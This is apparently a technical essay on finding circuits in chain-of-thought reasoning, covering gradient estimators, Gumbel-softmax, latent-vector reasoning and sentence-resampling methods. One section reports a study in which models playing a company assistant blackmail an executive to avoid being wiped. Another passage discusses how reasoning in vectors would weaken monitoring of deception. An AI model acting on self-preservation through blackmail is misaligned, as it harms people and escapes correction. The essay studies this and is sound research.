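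Garriga-Alonso had not implemented the method when he published the post, and he found it awkward to build with open-source software. vLLM, a popular program for generating text quickly, has no simple way to mix clean and corrupted activations. He describes Hugging Face's library, which is easier to modify, as having only "quadratic sampling". This presumably means that the work grows with the square of the text's length, as it does when software reprocesses all earlier text for each new token. A 5,000-token trace would then require processing about 12.5 million token positions instead of 5,000. He also wanted to compute the gradients from the same stored keys and values that the model used while writing. These obstacles are practical, and better software could remove them.

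### The missing term

Garriga-Alonso writes the gradient of the loss as the average of *D* times the gradient of log *p*(τ). That is correct if *D* depends only on the sampled tokens, which is how he first introduces policy gradients. But the loss he then defines also takes the mixed model's output as an input. That output changes with *z* even when the text stays the same, so the gradient needs both of the terms derived earlier:

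∂*L*/∂*z*ⱼ = E[ *D* · ∂log *p*(τ)/∂*z*ⱼ + ∂*D*/∂*z*ⱼ ]

The term ∂*D*/∂*z*ⱼ, averaged over traces, is the direct effect, and the published formula omits it. In the earlier example, where the model writes token A or token B before answering, the formula's score for the component that influences the choice of token would be slightly low, at 0.175 instead of 0.195. But the other component raises the chance of success by 0.05 without affecting which token the model writes, so the formula would give it a score of zero and leave it out of the circuit. A frozen-trace gradient includes the direct effect but omits the text-mediated one.

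Restoring the term takes almost no extra computation. Following Schulman and colleagues, one can compute both terms in a single backward pass from *D*̂ · log *p*(τ) + *D*, where *D*̂ has the same value as *D* but is treated as a constant.

The extra term is necessary when the loss *D* is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, as it often is in circuit discovery. The published formula is complete without it when *D* is a pass-or-fail score for the model's sampled answer and log *p*(τ) includes the answer's tokens, because the direct effect then appears in the answer's log-probability.

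### How many traces it takes

The estimator is right on average, but an estimate from a single trace can be far off. In the A/B example, the scores are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the chances of success are 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying the score by an outcome of 1 or 0 gives three results: +0.5 when the model writes A and succeeds (45% of traces), −0.5 when it writes B and succeeds (10%), and 0 when it fails (45%). The mean is still 0.175.

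The variance of one trace's result is about 0.107. Averaging over *N* traces divides the variance by *N*, so a standard error of 0.0175, a tenth of the true value, requires about 350 traces.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the outcome reduces this number. The baseline is usually the average outcome, here 0.55. Subtracting it doesn't change the estimator's average, because the average score is always zero. This is because the probabilities of all traces add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0. But the subtraction makes failures informative. A failure after B used to contribute nothing and now contributes (0 − 0.55) × (−0.5) = +0.275, which is evidence that the model should write B less often. The variance falls to 0.031, and about 100 traces are enough.

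In practice, researchers estimate the baseline from the same batch of traces. Including a trace's own outcome in its baseline introduces a small bias, so each trace's baseline should be the average outcome of the others, as Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) describe in *PIPPS*.

If the answer is a single token, we can improve the estimate by using the answer's probability instead of sampling it. A trace with A then gives (0.9 − 0.55) × 0.5 = 0.175, and a trace with B gives (0.2 − 0.55) × (−0.5) = 0.175, so every trace gives exactly the right result. This happens only because the example has a single choice at even odds, but it shows that all of the remaining variance came from sampling the answer.

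Longer traces make estimation much harder. Suppose the model writes 999 more tokens after the first one, each a choice between two equally likely wordings that don't affect the answer. If the component also influences these choices, each one adds a random positive or negative amount to the score, and the outcome multiplies the whole sum. These amounts average to zero across many traces but don't cancel within a single trace. The table gives the number of traces needed for the same standard error of 0.0175, with outcomes of 1 or 0.

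| Trace | Variance of one result | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| One token, no baseline | 0.107 | about 350 |
| One token, with baseline | 0.031 | about 100 |
| 999 more tokens, each with a tenth of the first token's score | 0.65 | about 2,100 |
| 999 more tokens, each with the same size of score as the first | 62 | about 200,000 |

The true effect is 0.175 in every row. The extra tokens only add noise, because a single outcome at the end of the trace doesn't show which token was responsible for it. Williams found his multi-step version especially slow and gave the same explanation, that it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps.

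The problem persists in current language models. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the summed score as a random walk whose variance grows with the length of the text. They link this noise to sudden training failures, in which the gradient surges and the model's performance collapses. They reduce the noise with a baseline that changes from token to token and gives more weight to traces whose scores have been large so far. With this baseline, 4 samples per question worked as well as 32 did with a standard method.

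However, training tolerates errors better than attribution does, because a developer takes thousands of small steps and errors in one can cancel errors in the next. A researcher ranking components needs an accurate score for each one. But attribution makes one kind of variance reduction easier. The best constant baseline for a component is the average outcome weighted by the square of that component's score on each trace. Li, Xu and colleagues consider the corresponding calculation too computationally demanding for training because it requires the size of each trace's gradient. In attribution, the backward pass already gives every component's score on every trace, so a researcher could store these scores and choose a separate baseline for each component.

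### False positives

Scoring every component at once also creates many chances for error. Suppose the example in the third row of the table also had 10,000 components that influence the wording to the same small degree but have no effect on the answer. With 100 traces, the standard error for each of them would be about 0.08. By chance alone, about 260 of them would have scores above 0.175 in absolute value, the true effect of the component that matters, and the largest would be around 0.3. A circuit made from the top hundred components could therefore consist almost entirely of components that don't affect the answer.

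With 2,100 traces, the largest of the 10,000 false scores would be around 0.07, and the real component would stand out. But 0.175 is a big effect for one component. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a component with a tenth of the effect would need a hundred times as many for the same relative precision.

The errors are also correlated across components, because every component is scored on the same traces. If the successful traces happen to be wordier than the failures, every component that makes the model wordier gets too high a score, and together these components might look like a coherent circuit. Repeating the ranking on fresh traces would expose most of these errors, because a score that is high only by chance tends to fall the second time.

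### Butterfly effects

A commenter on the post was reasonably persuaded but worried that a tiny change early in a trace could lead to a completely different ending, so the method might approximate the true effects poorly. Garriga-Alonso replied that if the system really is chaotic, there is no good way to estimate the average. Alternatively, he wrote, the effects of neurons might be fairly regular even though this estimate of them is erratic, in which case resampling many rollouts with and without a neuron could work better. He added that earlier work had found policy gradients to be much less chaotic than the reparameterization trick, which backpropagates through the random steps.

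Chaos makes a single rollout unpredictable, but the average of a bounded outcome is still easy to estimate, so the first reply is too large a concession. The earlier figure of 400 rollouts for a standard error of 2.5 percentage points holds no matter how sensitive each rollout is to small changes.

The slope of that average is harder to estimate, and the choice of method matters. Backpropagating through many steps multiplies one slope per step. If each slope is 1.1, the product after 100 steps is about 14,000, and if each is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. In *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues simulated a walking robot with random movements. When they fixed the random draws, the loss became a jagged function of the controller's settings as the number of steps grew. Averaging over different draws made the loss much smoother, but the variance of the backpropagated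 gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

Parmas and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated cart that swings up a pole and balances it. Moving from one controller setting to another raised the variance of the backpropagated gradient about 400,000-fold, so an accurate estimate would have needed about 400 million simulated runs. Score-function estimators gave accurate gradients with a few hundred runs. They also measured the slope by comparing average results at settings some distance apart, and it agreed with the score-function estimates, so the average was smooth even where individual runs were chaotic.

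These experiments support Garriga-Alonso's claim about policy gradients, but they are weaker evidence for his method than they seem. The method that performed so badly, backpropagating through the random step, isn't an alternative for sampled text because it gives a gradient of zero. The cart's episodes lasted about 30 steps, compared with thousands of tokens in a chain of thought. The estimators in *PIPPS* also used a differentiable model of the cart and shared information between runs, which plain REINFORCE does not do. On a unicycle-balancing task, score-function gradients did worse than backpropagated ones, with learning succeeding 47% of the time compared with 80%.

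Randomness helped the score-function method. When Parmas and colleagues cut the noise variance in one version of the cart task to a hundredth, the method's success rate fell from 96% to 57%. Sampling at a low temperature should cause a similar difficulty in a language model. Dividing the logits by a small temperature makes the scores larger whenever two tokens have similar logits, and greedy decoding leaves no variation from which to estimate a gradient.

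At ordinary temperatures, the random draws also limit how steeply the average outcome can change. An inequality from Mohamed and colleagues implies that the slope of this average is never larger than the standard deviation of the outcome times the standard deviation of the score. This limit is about 0.8 per unit of *z* for the 1,000-token traces in the third row of the table and about 8 for those in the last row. If the token scores stay the same size, the limit grows with the square root of the trace's length, far slower than the exponential growth in Metz and colleagues' backpropagated gradients.

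A slope of 8 would still be a problem, because the success rate could go from 0 to 1 while *z* moves by an eighth. The slope at one point would then be a poor guide to the effect of removing the component altogether. The commenter's worry is reasonable in this form, and it applies to any method that predicts the effect of a large intervention from a local slope. Integrated gradients would help only if the points on the path were close enough together.

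Whether chains of thought behave like this has to be tested, because length alone doesn't determine it. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) reports a test with a simulated physical chain, in which gradients spread further apart over time when the chain bounced between two walls but not when it hit a single wall and moved away. The survey recommends comparing the variance of a backpropagated gradient with that of a gradient-free estimate at the intended length. For text, the corresponding test would compare policy-gradient scores for a few components with the results of changing those components and resampling.

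Resampling may well be more accurate for any one component, as Garriga-Alonso suspected. In the A/B example, a researcher could set *z* to +1 for half the rollouts and −1 for the other half, then divide the difference in success rates by 2. Leaving out the direct effect, this gives about 0.16 instead of 0.175, because the sigmoid curves between those points. A standard error of 0.0175 takes about 720 rollouts, even with 999 irrelevant tokens added, because the calculation uses only the outcomes. The policy gradient needs about 2,100 traces in the milder long case and 200,000 in the other.

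But resampling needs new rollouts for each component. Testing 10,000 components would take about 7 million rollouts, whereas the policy gradient scores them all on the same 2,100 traces. If the noise is closer to the milder case, a researcher could use the policy gradient to pick a hundred candidates and then test each by resampling, which would take about 72,000 more rollouts.

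## Would a smooth substitute for sampling remove the obstacle?

The gradient vanishes because the text jumps from one token to another, so one could replace the jump with a smooth substitute and backpropagate as usual. Researchers have long used this method to train networks that make random choices. But attribution also requires the gradient to describe the model as it ordinarily runs.

### Separating the noise from the model

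The reparameterization trick rewrites a random draw as a smooth function of the distribution's parameters and noise from a fixed distribution. A draw from a normal distribution, for example, becomes μ + σε, where ε is the noise. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) explain in *The Concrete Distribution* that backpropagating through the rewritten draw gives gradient estimates that are correct on average and usually vary little.

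Token sampling can be rewritten in a similar way, using the Gumbel-max trick. For each token on the list, the software draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1, computes *g* = −log(−log *u*), and adds this "Gumbel noise" to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability, so it is equivalent to sampling from the softmax directly.

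If we fix the noise for every token at every position, the trace becomes a deterministic function of the model's activations, but the function still jumps. In the earlier example, token A starts sound reasoning and token B starts confused reasoning. Let A's logit be *z* and B's be 0, with noise of 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B. At *z* = 0, A's total is 1 higher than B's, so A is chosen, and this doesn't change until *z* falls below −1. The function jumps at *z* = −1 and has zero slope everywhere else, as with any other way of choosing a token.

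### Blending the tokens

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison and colleagues independently proposed replacing "pick the largest" with a softmax. Each token then gets a weight

*y*ᵢ = exp((*l*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((*l*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/τ)

Here *l*ᵢ is the token's logit, and τ now stands for a temperature that controls the blending. The next pass receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the *y*'s, instead of one token's embedding. When A leads by 1 and τ is 1, this input is 73% A and 27% B. At τ = 0.1, it is over 99.99% A. The weights change smoothly with *z*, so backpropagation can continue through them.

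The resulting slope is biased. In the example, the true text-mediated slope is 0.175. Suppose the chance of success rises in a straight line from 0.2 to 0.9 as the input moves from B to A. The blended model then gives these results at *z* = 0:

| τ | Average slope | Variance of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.174 | 0.17 |

Lowering τ removes the bias but increases the variance, a trade-off that Jang and colleagues describe. At τ = 0.1, most draws are almost purely A or B and have a slope near zero, while a few near-ties have very steep slopes. The policy gradient with a baseline had a variance of only 0.031 in this example, even with pass-or-fail outcomes.

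The straight line was also a generous assumption. If the chance of success follows the S-shaped curve from the earlier embedding discussion, which is flat at both tokens, the average slope at τ = 1 rises from 0.117 to 0.140. The true value stays at 0.175 because both curves give the same chance of success after each real token. The blended run never contains a pure A or a pure B, so its gradient depends entirely on how the model responds to mixtures.

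### Real tokens with borrowed slopes

The straight-through estimator keeps the real token in the forward pass and changes only the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In their version, a neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random, but the backward pass computes the gradient as if the output equalled the input. They call the estimator clearly biased. Its gradient has the right sign for a single layer of such neurons, but they don't guarantee this when the gradient passes back through more layers.

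In the A/B example, the straight line has a slope of 0.7 at both tokens, so this rule gives 0.7, four times the true value. Multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid, 0.25, corrects the result to 0.175. But on the S-shaped curve, both versions of the rule give 0, because the curve is flat at A and at B.

Jang and colleagues' straight-through version feeds the winning token into the next pass but uses the slopes of the blended weights in the backward pass. At τ = 1, it gives 0.117 for the straight line and 0 for the S-shaped curve.

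These biases often do little harm in training. Bengio and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits while random switches turned off parts of the network. The straight-through estimator reached a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for an unbiased score-function estimator. Jang and colleagues trained networks to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half, using layers of 20 random choices with ten options each. Gumbel-softmax reached a loss of 59.0 and its straight-through version 59.7, compared with 73.1 for the score-function estimator.

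However, a network trained with Gumbel-softmax learns to work with blends, and its developers can check afterwards that it also works with hard choices. In circuit discovery, the model's weights are already fixed and were learned from real tokens. In ordinary use, the model never receives an average of the embeddings of "John" and "There". It might treat that average as one of the two words, as a third word or as noise, and the features that respond to it might play no part in normal reasoning. The next token is also a blend, computed from a context that already contains one. After a thousand such steps, the researcher could have an accurate gradient of a computation that the model never performs when it samples real tokens.

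Straight-through gradients avoid this in the forward pass because every activation comes from real text. However, the gradient at a token's embedding still may not predict the effect of switching to another token.

EAP-IG also runs the model on blended token vectors and still finds good circuits, so blends can be useful. But EAP-IG averages gradients along the whole path between two matched prompts, whereas Gumbel-softmax takes the gradient at one random mixture per draw. Gumbel-softmax scores for a chain of thought would therefore need checking against real interventions.

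### Replaying the same noise

Even without a gradient, a researcher can change a component, regenerate the text with the same noise, and see where it diverges from the original. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to study how a particular text would have differed if a modified model had generated it.

For text that already exists, the method first reconstructs noise that could have produced it. At each position, it draws a total score for the token that was chosen, then draws lower total scores for all the other tokens. Subtracting the logits from these scores leaves the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the result is one of several plausible counterfactuals.

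The sampling method also affects which token an intervention produces. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the software lays these end to end from 0 to 1 and draws the point 0.65, which selects C. An intervention then raises A to 0.4 and shrinks B and C in proportion, to about 0.26 and 0.34. The same point now selects B, although B is no more likely relative to C than before. With fixed Gumbel noise, the sampled token can change only to one whose logit has risen relative to its own. Both methods sample tokens with the same probabilities, so they give the same average effects but can give different counterfactual versions of a particular trace. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that choosing Gumbel noise is an assumption.

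Ravfogel and colleagues tested how narrowly several interventions change a model. One of them, MEMIT, edits a fact by slightly changing the MLP weights, and they used it to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL. On continuations of up to 25 tokens about unrelated subjects from Wikipedia, MEMIT's edits changed about 10–15% of the text, the least of any intervention they tried. On 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals named Rome and the rest still named Paris. Other details also changed, and a museum established "in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre" became one established in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The researchers attribute part of this drift to small differences in token choice accumulating.

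For circuit discovery, the first changed token shows where a component started to affect the text. Shared noise can also make the average effect much easier to measure. In the A/B example, raising *z* from 0 to 0.1 raised the chance of success by 0.0195. Measuring this increase with a standard error of 0.002 takes about 123,000 pairs of independent rollouts. If both rollouts in a pair use the same noise, about 4,800 pairs are enough, because most pairs are then identical and add no random variation.

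This advantage shrinks once the texts diverge, because the same noise then acts on different logits. If 63% of traces change somewhere and their new outcomes are unrelated to the originals, sharing noise cuts the number of pairs needed by a factor of only about 1.6. Each component also needs its own rollouts. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise for a different purpose, to control how closely generated versions of student writing resemble the originals.

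### Models that reason in vectors

Some models avoid the sampling step. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which takes the vector that the last layer produces at the final position and uses it directly as the next input, without turning it into a token. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", the model returns to text and writes the answer. Unlike a blend of tokens, these vectors are the model's actual inputs during reasoning, so a gradient through them describes the real computation.

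They trained GPT-2 in stages, first on written reasoning and then with vectors replacing more and more of the written steps. The table gives its percentage accuracy on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of made-up categories.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut with six vectors | 34.1 | 97.0 |
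| Same staged training, no vectors | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |

On ProsQA, most of the gain came from the training schedule, since the model did almost as well without any vectors. On GSM8K, the vectors helped, but less than written reasoning did.

Choosing when to stop generating vectors is still a discrete decision. Hao and colleagues tried using a classifier to make it, but a fixed number of vectors worked about as well, so they used that for simplicity. This decision is a much smaller obstacle than sampled text. If *s*ₖ is the probability of stopping after *k* vectors and *q*ₖ is the probability of success from there, the overall probability of success is the sum of *s*ₖ*q*ₖ over *k*. With at most six vectors, this sum has seven smooth terms, whereas a sum over written traces has too many terms to compute.

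Gradients may also become unstable over long chains, as they did in the robot and cart simulations. If each step multiplies the gradient by 1.1, six steps multiply it by only about 1.8, so experiments with six vectors are weak evidence of whether gradients would remain useful over thousands.

### What researchers have found inside them

If the blocked gradient were the main obstacle to finding circuits in reasoning, latent-CoT models should be much easier to analyze. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It studies CODI, a successor to Coconut in which the model learns to match, just before the answer, the internal state it would have had after a written chain of thought. The version studied had three layers and used six vectors. The task was to start with one number and repeatedly multiply by the next and add 1, keeping only the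 remainder after division by 50. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 16, the remainder of 13 × 5 + 1 = 66.

Liang and Pan changed one input number and patched activations from the original run into the altered one. When they changed the second number, patching the marker that precedes the vectors restored every answer. Patching the first vector restored about 80% and the second about 70%, while the later vectors restored none. When they changed the third number, patching the vectors had no effect, but patching the answer position restored every answer. The model therefore computes the intermediate value early in the vector chain and sends the third number straight to the answer position, where it combines the two. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the vectors and their surrounding markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%.

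They could decode the intermediate value from all six vectors, including those that had no effect when patched. So a value can be decodable at a position that has no measurable effect on the answer.

The step-by-step pattern broke down on problems with four or more steps, where the researchers could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate values. They link this to how much the answer depends on earlier steps. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so much of the information from earlier steps no longer matters. With a prime number in place of 50, multiplying by anything except zero loses no information. The model then did worse, and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to decode.

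Other evidence is also mixed. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found that a CODI model solving three-step maths problems stores the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six vectors. But *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that Coconut and CODI models often don't need their vectors, and can give the same answers on logic datasets without any. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) tried to repair corrupted runs by restoring activations at chosen positions. Restoring the vectors recovered none of the performance on a task that required following links through a graph. On arithmetic, restoring all the vectors together worked better than restoring the prompt activations in three of the four models.

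These findings come from patching, decoding and removing vectors, not from gradients through the chain. The models use six vectors in the same positions on every problem, with no randomness between them, so it is practical to patch every position and compare problems directly. Written traces lack both advantages. The success of these studies is therefore weak evidence that the missing gradient is what holds back circuit discovery, because the models also remove several other difficulties.

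*GradCuit* (2026) inserts adjustable vectors at a middle layer and improves them for each problem, using reward-weighted gradients from the generated tokens. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points over ordinary chain of thought. The paper also reports that, based on the gradients, words that connect steps of reasoning play an important role. But the model still generates discrete tokens, so the method needs rewards to weight the gradients, much as a policy gradient does.

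### Are vectors easier to understand than text?

The forum post *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues in favor of these models because each vector compresses a whole thought that would otherwise take many tokens. It also predicts that attempts to interpret written reasoning directly will eventually fail, so giving up the text would lose little in the long run. A researcher who wants to find circuits could add that gradients pass between the vectors, so one backward pass can score components throughout the reasoning.

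*Reflections on Neuralese*, whose title uses a common nickname for reasoning in vectors, stresses that people can currently catch a large share of deception in language models by reading their chains of thought. They couldn't read vectors in the same way. Decoding tools might replace some of this monitoring. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that shifting stored vectors along directions found by probes improved the performance of models with up to 8 billion parameters. This is evidence that the directions matter to the computation, but a monitor would also need to know what they mean.

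The case for vectors is strongest for short arithmetic, where researchers have located particular values in particular vectors. It is weaker for longer problems, which most need a long chain of thought. In Liang and Pan's four-step problems, every operation between the six vectors is differentiable, but most of the intermediate values cannot be read from the vectors.

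## What can be learned by resampling the text instead?

A researcher can cut off a chain of thought after any sentence and let the model write the rest again. Resampling this way requires neither gradients nor access to the model's internals. It also measures effects that a frozen trace cannot show, such as the 0.7 difference in the chance of success between tokens A and B in the earlier example.

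### Removing one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use resampling to measure how much each sentence in a trace matters to the final answer. For a sentence *S*, they do the following:

1. They keep everything before *S* and sample 100 rollouts. Each begins with whatever the model writes in place of *S*.
2. They keep *S* as well and sample 100 rollouts from the point after it.
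3. From the first set, they drop the rollouts whose opening sentence means much the same as *S*. A separate model turns sentences into vectors, and a replacement counts as different if its cosine similarity to *S* is below 0.8.
4. They compare the final answers in the two sets using the KL divergence. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance.

The rollouts that keep sentence 12 are also the ones that replace sentence 13, so each position needs only one set of 100.

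Dropping the paraphrases can greatly change the estimated importance of *S*. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time after *S* and 20% of the time after a sentence with a different meaning. If 60 of the 100 replacements only reword *S*, the measured success rate without *S* is 62%, and *S* seems to raise the success rate by 28 percentage points instead of 70. Filtering out the paraphrases corrects the difference to 70 points but leaves 40 rollouts for estimating the success rate without *S*. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become noisy when few replacements differ in meaning, such as fewer than ten. The filtered score also ignores how likely the model was to write something else, so a sentence that it writes 99% of the time can still score highly.

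They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. They chose ten hard maths problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time, since no sentence can change the outcome of a problem the model always gets right. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

Another language model sorted the sentences by function. Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"), had the greatest counterfactual importance. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but were less important. The same pattern appeared in a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

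An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This test ranks the sentences differently, with calculations mattering most. A plan contains no answer, so it doesn't help much when the model has to answer at once. It helps by leading the model to write the calculations.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and a zero in front of it doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and the success rate of the rollouts jumps. Forcing the model to answer immediately doesn't reveal this sentence's effect, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

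The same rollouts also show how one sentence affects later ones. In a problem about page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made a sentence about going through each step again 32 percentage points more likely.

### Do the same sentences stand out inside the model?

If a sentence steers the rest of the trace, it might receive more attention from later sentences. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from those at least four sentences later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few sentences. How strongly each head did this was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two halves of the problem set. Receiver heads mostly attended to sentences involving planning, uncertainty or checking.

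Agreement with resampling was weaker. The rank correlation between the attention a sentence gets from receiver heads and its effect on later sentences averaged 0.22 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) and was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Position complicates the comparison because a late sentence shares the same attention with more earlier ones.

Attention weights don't show causes, so the researchers also blocked all later attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how the model's predictions changed over the rest of the unchanged text. These changes correlated with the resampling scores at 0.20, or at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Perfect agreement isn't expected, because attention suppression estimates only direct effects, while resampling includes everything that follows from a sentence. Suppression also creates an unusual situation in which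 the text refers to a sentence the model can't attend to. Both attention measures are much faster than resampling, but their correlations with it are too low for either to replace it.

In the problem about binary digits, suppression linked the sentence that doubts the 20-bit answer to the later conflict with 19, and that conflict to the explanation about leading zeros. Bogdan and colleagues tentatively call this a "CoT circuit", but its nodes are sentences, so it doesn't identify the heads or features that connect them.

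### When the idea comes back

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may write something similar a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues therefore resample from any later sentence that is close in meaning to the original, and repeat this until the idea no longer reappears. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then compare outcomes when the original sentence is present with outcomes when its content is absent from the rest of the trace.

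They applied this to a scenario in which a model playing a company's AI assistant learns from emails that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some traces end with the model threatening to expose him. They took 20 such traces from each of four reasoning models.

Completely removing sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had little effect on the outcomes, although many of these traces contain them and they look like the reason for the blackmail. The KL divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003, less than for planning sentences. For two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. The self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

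The result for plans is partly built into the measure, because a trace in which nothing resembles a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever first gave the model the idea. This would tend to inflate scores, so the low score for survival statements is more informative. Macar and colleagues don't treat that low score as proof that self-preservation plays no part, because their test covers only the text. A feature that represents survival could push the model towards blackmail at every position, whether or not the model writes about survival, and removing the sentence would leave that feature in place.

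Macar and colleagues also tested whether the replacement text has to come from the model itself. They inserted doubts, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into traces that were heading toward blackmail. Handwritten sentences, and sentences borrowed from other traces, mostly had effects near zero. When they instead resampled at that point until the model wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were larger, and some insertions eliminated blackmail. The model's immediate plan changed about equally often in both cases, but the model ignored about a quarter of the outside sentences and only 11% of its own.

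*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports sampling eight continuations after each of seven kinds of interference with the reasoning. The nine models mostly still reached the right answer, and larger models recovered more often. An edit that has no effect may therefore show only that the model detected a problem and corrected it.

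### Testing a trace without continuing it

Scoring one trace by resampling takes about 30 million tokens, with 100 rollouts at each of 144 sentences and half the trace left to write on average. AttriCoT, a method from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), generates no text. It divides the question and the trace into units, such as sentences. It then deletes one unit, runs the model over what remains and records the log-probability of every later unit. After doing this for each unit, it fits a linear model that gives a score to every pair of units.

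One forward pass shows how deleting a unit affects all later units, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of units. A trace of 144 sentences takes about 150 passes, including a few for the question. Together these passes cover roughly 600,000 tokens, and the model can process the tokens within each pass in parallel.

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with Bogdan and colleagues' attention suppression on four models and five datasets, and AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 combinations. They used the usual deletion test, which is very close to what AttriCoT measures. Judging by the scores, models also seem to rely less on the question after the opening sentences, then refer back to it more in the middle or later part of the trace. Wei and colleagues interpret this as the model checking its answer.

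AttriCoT explains why the text in one trace was likely, given the text before it. Deleting the proposal to convert 66666 to decimal would make the next sentence, "Let's try that approach", harder to predict, so the proposal should get a high score. But it would get the same score even if every alternative also led to the answer 19.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces short instead of editing them. They stop the reasoning after each sentence, make the model answer, and record the answer and the model's confidence. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, confidence was usually near either its starting level or its final one. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the "commitment boundary". On one set of maths problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest.

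The boundary often came early, after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the dataset, and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. Sentences after it often questioned or rechecked the answer, but the forced answer stayed essentially the same. Scalena and colleagues therefore call these later sentences epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. The figures cover only traces in which reasoning clearly increased the model's confidence, and exclude questions the model answered correctly without reasoning.

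To test the idea, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 and made the model answer again. They either changed numbers only after the boundary, or cut the trace off at the boundary and changed numbers in what was left. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same in each condition.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes after the boundary | Changes up to the boundary, rest cut off |
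|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The earlier part clearly matters more. But when half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of answers changed, so the later text can still affect the answer. The later text may usually leave the answer unchanged because it is consistent with that answer.

The boundary also depends on forced answers, which don't measure the value of plans. It therefore marks where the model can give its final answer, and the choice that led there may have come much earlier. Bogdan and colleagues use a stricter cut-off for their own analysis, stopping where more than 98% of rollouts give the same answer. Rollouts allow the model to continue reasoning and change its answer. Either cut-off could narrow the search for circuits by excluding the end of the trace.

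### From sentences to components

All these scores are for sentences, whereas a circuit consists of heads, neurons or features. To score a component in the same way, a researcher can ablate it throughout each new rollout, for instance by setting its output to zero. The change in the success rate is the component's total effect, through both the text and attention.

Bogdan and colleagues ablated groups of receiver heads and, for comparison, the same number of other heads from each layer. They used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each. The model solved 64.1% of the problems with all 1,920 heads working. The table gives its accuracy after ablation.

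| Heads ablated | Receiver heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. At 512, the gap of about 10 points was significant (*p* = 0.02), so receiver heads seem to matter more than others. But this clear difference appeared only with over a quarter of all heads ablated, and by then the model had probably lost much else besides its ability to find important sentences.

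Scoring components one at a time takes far more computation. With 10,000 components, 100 rollouts each and 4,208 tokens per rollout, a single prompt requires about 4.2 billion tokens, which would take almost five days to generate at 10,000 tokens a second. A million SAE features would take about 16 months.

Even then, chance would produce many false positives, as it can with policy gradients. If the model succeeds half the time and 10,000 components have no effect, more than 500 of them would still seem to change the success rate by at least 10 percentage points.

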